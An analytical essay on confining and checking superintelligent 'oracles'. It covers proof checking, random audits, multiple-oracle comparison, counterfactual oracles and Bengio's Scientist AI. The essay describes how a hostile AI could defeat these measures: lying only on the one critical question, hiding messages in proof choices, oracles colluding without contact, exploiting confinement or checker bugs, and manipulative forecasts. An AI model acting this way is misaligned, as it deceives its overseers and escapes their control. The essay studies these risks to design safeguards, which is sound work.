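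The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four tests. Lean's library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, working from an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not reach them. A proof confined this much loses almost none of its usefulness.

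In 2010 Christiano said that a provably secure checker for such a proof already existed. Events in 2026 suggest more caution. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and that people discovered several in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid. Some wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen one try this unless asked. He wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound. This checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's file.

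Better checkers, however, still leave the AI free to choose which proof it gives. If each of the 17 million lines left the AI one two-way choice, such as between two names for a variable, the file could carry 17 million bits, or as much information as 2,800 to 5,700 pages of English. People who only want to know that the theorem is true can ignore all of those choices. But mathematicians also want the ideas, which Aaronson, by Torres's account, expects them to spend years extracting. They will be learning from a text that the AI had enormous freedom in writing. This risk seems small in number theory, because a bad idea will eventually fail to prove anything, but it would be larger if the file were about how to design an AI.

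### Checking a random sample

Many answers can be checked, but only with a lot of work. For these answers, which can be of any length, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2012 that keepers check a random selection. If a thousand randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the keepers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. If a fraction p of all the answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.003.

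The 0.3% limit on the rate of false answers holds even if the AI lies deliberately, as long as it can't predict which answers people will check. But that rate still allows 300 lies among 100,000 answers, and a hostile AI may need only one. If it lied once, a random check of 1,000 answers would have a 99% chance of missing the lie. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the keepers would have to check 95,000 answers, and they would then have little need for the AI.

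If errors fell at random in the power station example, an error rate of 0.3% would cost the keepers about $165 million on average, a small part of the $5 billion that honest advice was worth to them. But a hostile AI would choose its errors. It could answer 99,999 routine questions correctly and lie about the one flawed station, at a cost of $100 billion.

The keepers can improve their odds by always checking the most important answers and sampling the rest. They can also punish lies. If they check 1% of the answers, the AI gains nothing on average by lying as long as the punishment is at least 99 times as bad for it as a successful lie is good. This threat might keep an AI honest about small matters, but a lie that freed it could be worth more to it than anything the keepers could take away.

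Random checks are much better at measuring carelessness than at catching deliberate deception. They also reveal little about kinds of questions that weren't sampled. A perfect record on the strength of steel is weak evidence about advice on taxes, and if people can check only the answers about steel, a hostile AI can confine its lies to the tax advice.

### Comparing several oracles

The three Oxford authors also considered comparing the answers of several oracles. If a question has one right answer and the oracles can't communicate, the truth is the natural answer for them to agree on, since liars would all have to pick the same lie. Suppose that each of three oracles independently has a 10% chance of being hostile. The chance that all three are hostile is 0.1%, and in every other case a lie will produce a disagreement. The keepers won't be able to tell from the disagreement which oracle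 lied, but they will know to hold off on building anything based on the answers.

Oracles that learned from the same data by the same methods would probably go wrong in the same way, so their chances of failing are unlikely to be independent. For example, a second copy of a hostile program can't serve as a check on the first.

Hostile oracles might not need to communicate either. Yudkowsky argued that each of Christiano's genies could work out that the others were in the same position, and that they could settle on a joint plan without any contact, even if they had different goals. Jimrandomh replied that a genie would gain nothing from the plan if it cared above all about avoiding its own punishment, as Christiano had stipulated. Another reader, nshepperd, then described a plan the genies might agree on, in which genies that want paperclips, staples and buckets all refuse to give any proof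 except one with a hidden message that would lead people to release a machine that makes some of each.

Christiano conceded that this would defeat the scheme if the genies valued their share enough. He wanted genies with narrower desires, such as one that cares only about producing its first paperclip as soon as possible. Whether several oracles will conspire therefore depends on what the oracles want, and keepers who knew what they wanted would have much less reason to confine them.

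A second opinion from another AI is also weaker than a formal check. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls Lean a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Comparing the answers of two oracles also helps little when a question has many good answers. Two honest oracles would write different essays on how to reduce poverty, so the keepers would learn nothing from the difference.

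### The counterfactual oracle

An AI that can choose freely among many answers is still safe if it has no reason to choose one that manipulates its readers. The counterfactual oracle, the companion to the low-bandwidth oracle, is based on this idea. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would get the oracle released, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. If the keepers always shut the oracle down before reading its answer, it would gain nothing from that answer, but it would also have no reason to be helpful.

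Their solution is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads what it wrote. After it answers, a random event with a small probability decides whether to erase the answer. If the answer is erased, no human ever sees it, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the prediction. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and is shut down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

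R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here E is the erasure, and I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's prediction, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the oracle reports its true expectation. The oracle does best by answering

o = E(F | E)

which is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the prediction. (The first E in this formula stands for "expected value".) A manipulative answer can work only if somebody reads it, and in that case the oracle has already received its zero.

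Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with forecasts of company profits. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if the oracle said nothing. A published forecast affects investors and customers, so the actual profit becomes 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the forecast. The table compares the counterfactual oracle with one rewarded for forecasts that prove accurate after people have read them.

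| Oracle | Forecast | Actual profit once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 6 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 |
| Rewarded for accuracy when read | 10.5 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 |

The second oracle is perfectly accurate, but only because it has found a forecast that comes true when published. The counterfactual oracle is off by 1.8 because it ignores the effect of publishing its forecast. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle on 26 fictional companies, its error fell to zero on the unread forecasts but not on the published ones. Keepers who wanted to predict the outcome after publication could estimate the effect of publication themselves.

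The design does not limit the length of an answer, and the keepers can ask many questions at once by adding up the scores. This makes it the most ingenious of the proposals, but it has several drawbacks.

When an answer is erased, the keepers have to find out the truth. If they ask whether a treatment works, they must be ready to test it without having seen the answer. They also mustn't put an erased question to a second oracle. The first oracle might predict this and answer for a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence the design was meant to remove. With a 1% erasure rate, the keepers therefore lose about one answer in a hundred, and they can't choose which.

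A more serious limit is that some questions have no true answer unless people read the reply. The AI can usefully forecast the severity of next winter's flu, because the flu will come whether or not anyone sees the forecast, and health officials need to know what will happen without a warning. But if the question is "Which economic plan would work best for us?", the automatic system would have nothing to score, because nobody carries out a plan that nobody has read.

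The keepers could partly get around this by promising that, after an erasure, a team of scientists will spend a year on the problem and write a report, and then asking the oracle to predict that report. In the 99 cases out of 100 without an erasure, they can read a year's work at once, at whatever length the team would have written it. But they learn only what the team could have found out, so this question, like other safe ones, saves them time but doesn't give them a superhuman plan.

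The automatic system must also be impossible to manipulate. As SilentCal points out, the design makes the oracle's answers safe but does not constrain how it reaches them. More computing power could improve the oracle's score, so it might exploit a flaw in its confinement to get more. SilentCal's proposal, which the post labels "Likely wrong", is to make the oracle certain that nothing it does affects the world, so that it has no reason to break out. If it stumbled into controlling other computers, it would assume that some other machine was responsible. SilentCal accepts that such an oracle would still need a separate method, such as Armstrong's, to keep its answers safe.

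All of this assumes that engineers can build an AI whose goal is exactly the reward in the formula. Developers train today's models by adjusting them until they score well, but a model can score well without having the score as its goal. The counterfactual design has an advantage here over training on people's approval, because its network learns only from answers that nobody read, so training never rewards it for manipulating readers.

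But an AI could have a goal from another source, such as earlier training on human writing. It could forecast accurately until an important question came up and then give a manipulative answer. At a 1% erasure rate, there would be a 99% chance that people would read that answer.

### Prediction without goals

Because it is hard to give an AI exactly the right goal, some researchers would rather build one that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world from observations without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, taking into account how uncertain they were.

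Suppose a theory with a 90% probability gives a new drug a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a rival theory with a 10% probability gives it a 50% chance. The overall probability of serious harm is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. The laws of probability determine this figure given the data and the starting assumptions, so an ideal Scientist AI could give no other answer. Bengio and colleagues would use it to speed up research, including AI safety research, and to block actions by other AI systems that it judged too likely to cause harm.

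This is close to the AI without goals that Chalmers thought probably infeasible in 2010. Even if it is feasible, people can easily turn it into an agent with a short program that queries it for the action most likely to achieve some aim, carries out that action, feeds back the result and repeats. The agent's aim would at least come from a person, which is better than an aim nobody knows, but the commercial pressure to build such programs would be as strong as the pressure to loosen any other restriction.

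It is also uncertain whether training would produce a pure predictor. No computer can consider every possible theory, so a capable system has to choose which ones to consider. Training that rewards good choices might produce a system that pursues goals. Defenders of the design can fairly reply that each question has only one correct probability, so any attempt to steer people would make the answer wrong, whereas an essay can manipulate people even if every sentence is true. But on a hard question nobody else knows the correct probability, so the keepers would not notice if the system changed the 5.9% to 4%.

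The Scientist AI also has the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts. If a bank's survival depends on what it predicts, there may be no single correct probability of survival until somebody specifies whether people will read the prediction.

### Questions with no cheap check

The more people want a superintelligence's judgment, the less likely they are to have an easy way of checking it. A computer can check a proof, and people can check a flu forecast by waiting to see what happens. There is no comparable way to check a new constitution, a plan for the world economy or a strategy for living with superintelligent machines.

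Current AI systems also do worse on open-ended tasks than on tasks whose results people can verify, a gap that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). One likely reason is that developers can let a model attempt a million problems that a program marks, but can't try out a million constitutions. The lack of a check therefore makes it harder both to train an AI to give good advice and to tell whether the advice is safe.

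This makes the tradeoff milder for today's models, because the most dangerous questions to ask them are often the ones they can help with least. A superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at those questions too. Its keepers would have much more to gain from asking it for a constitution, but they still could not check the answer without living under it.
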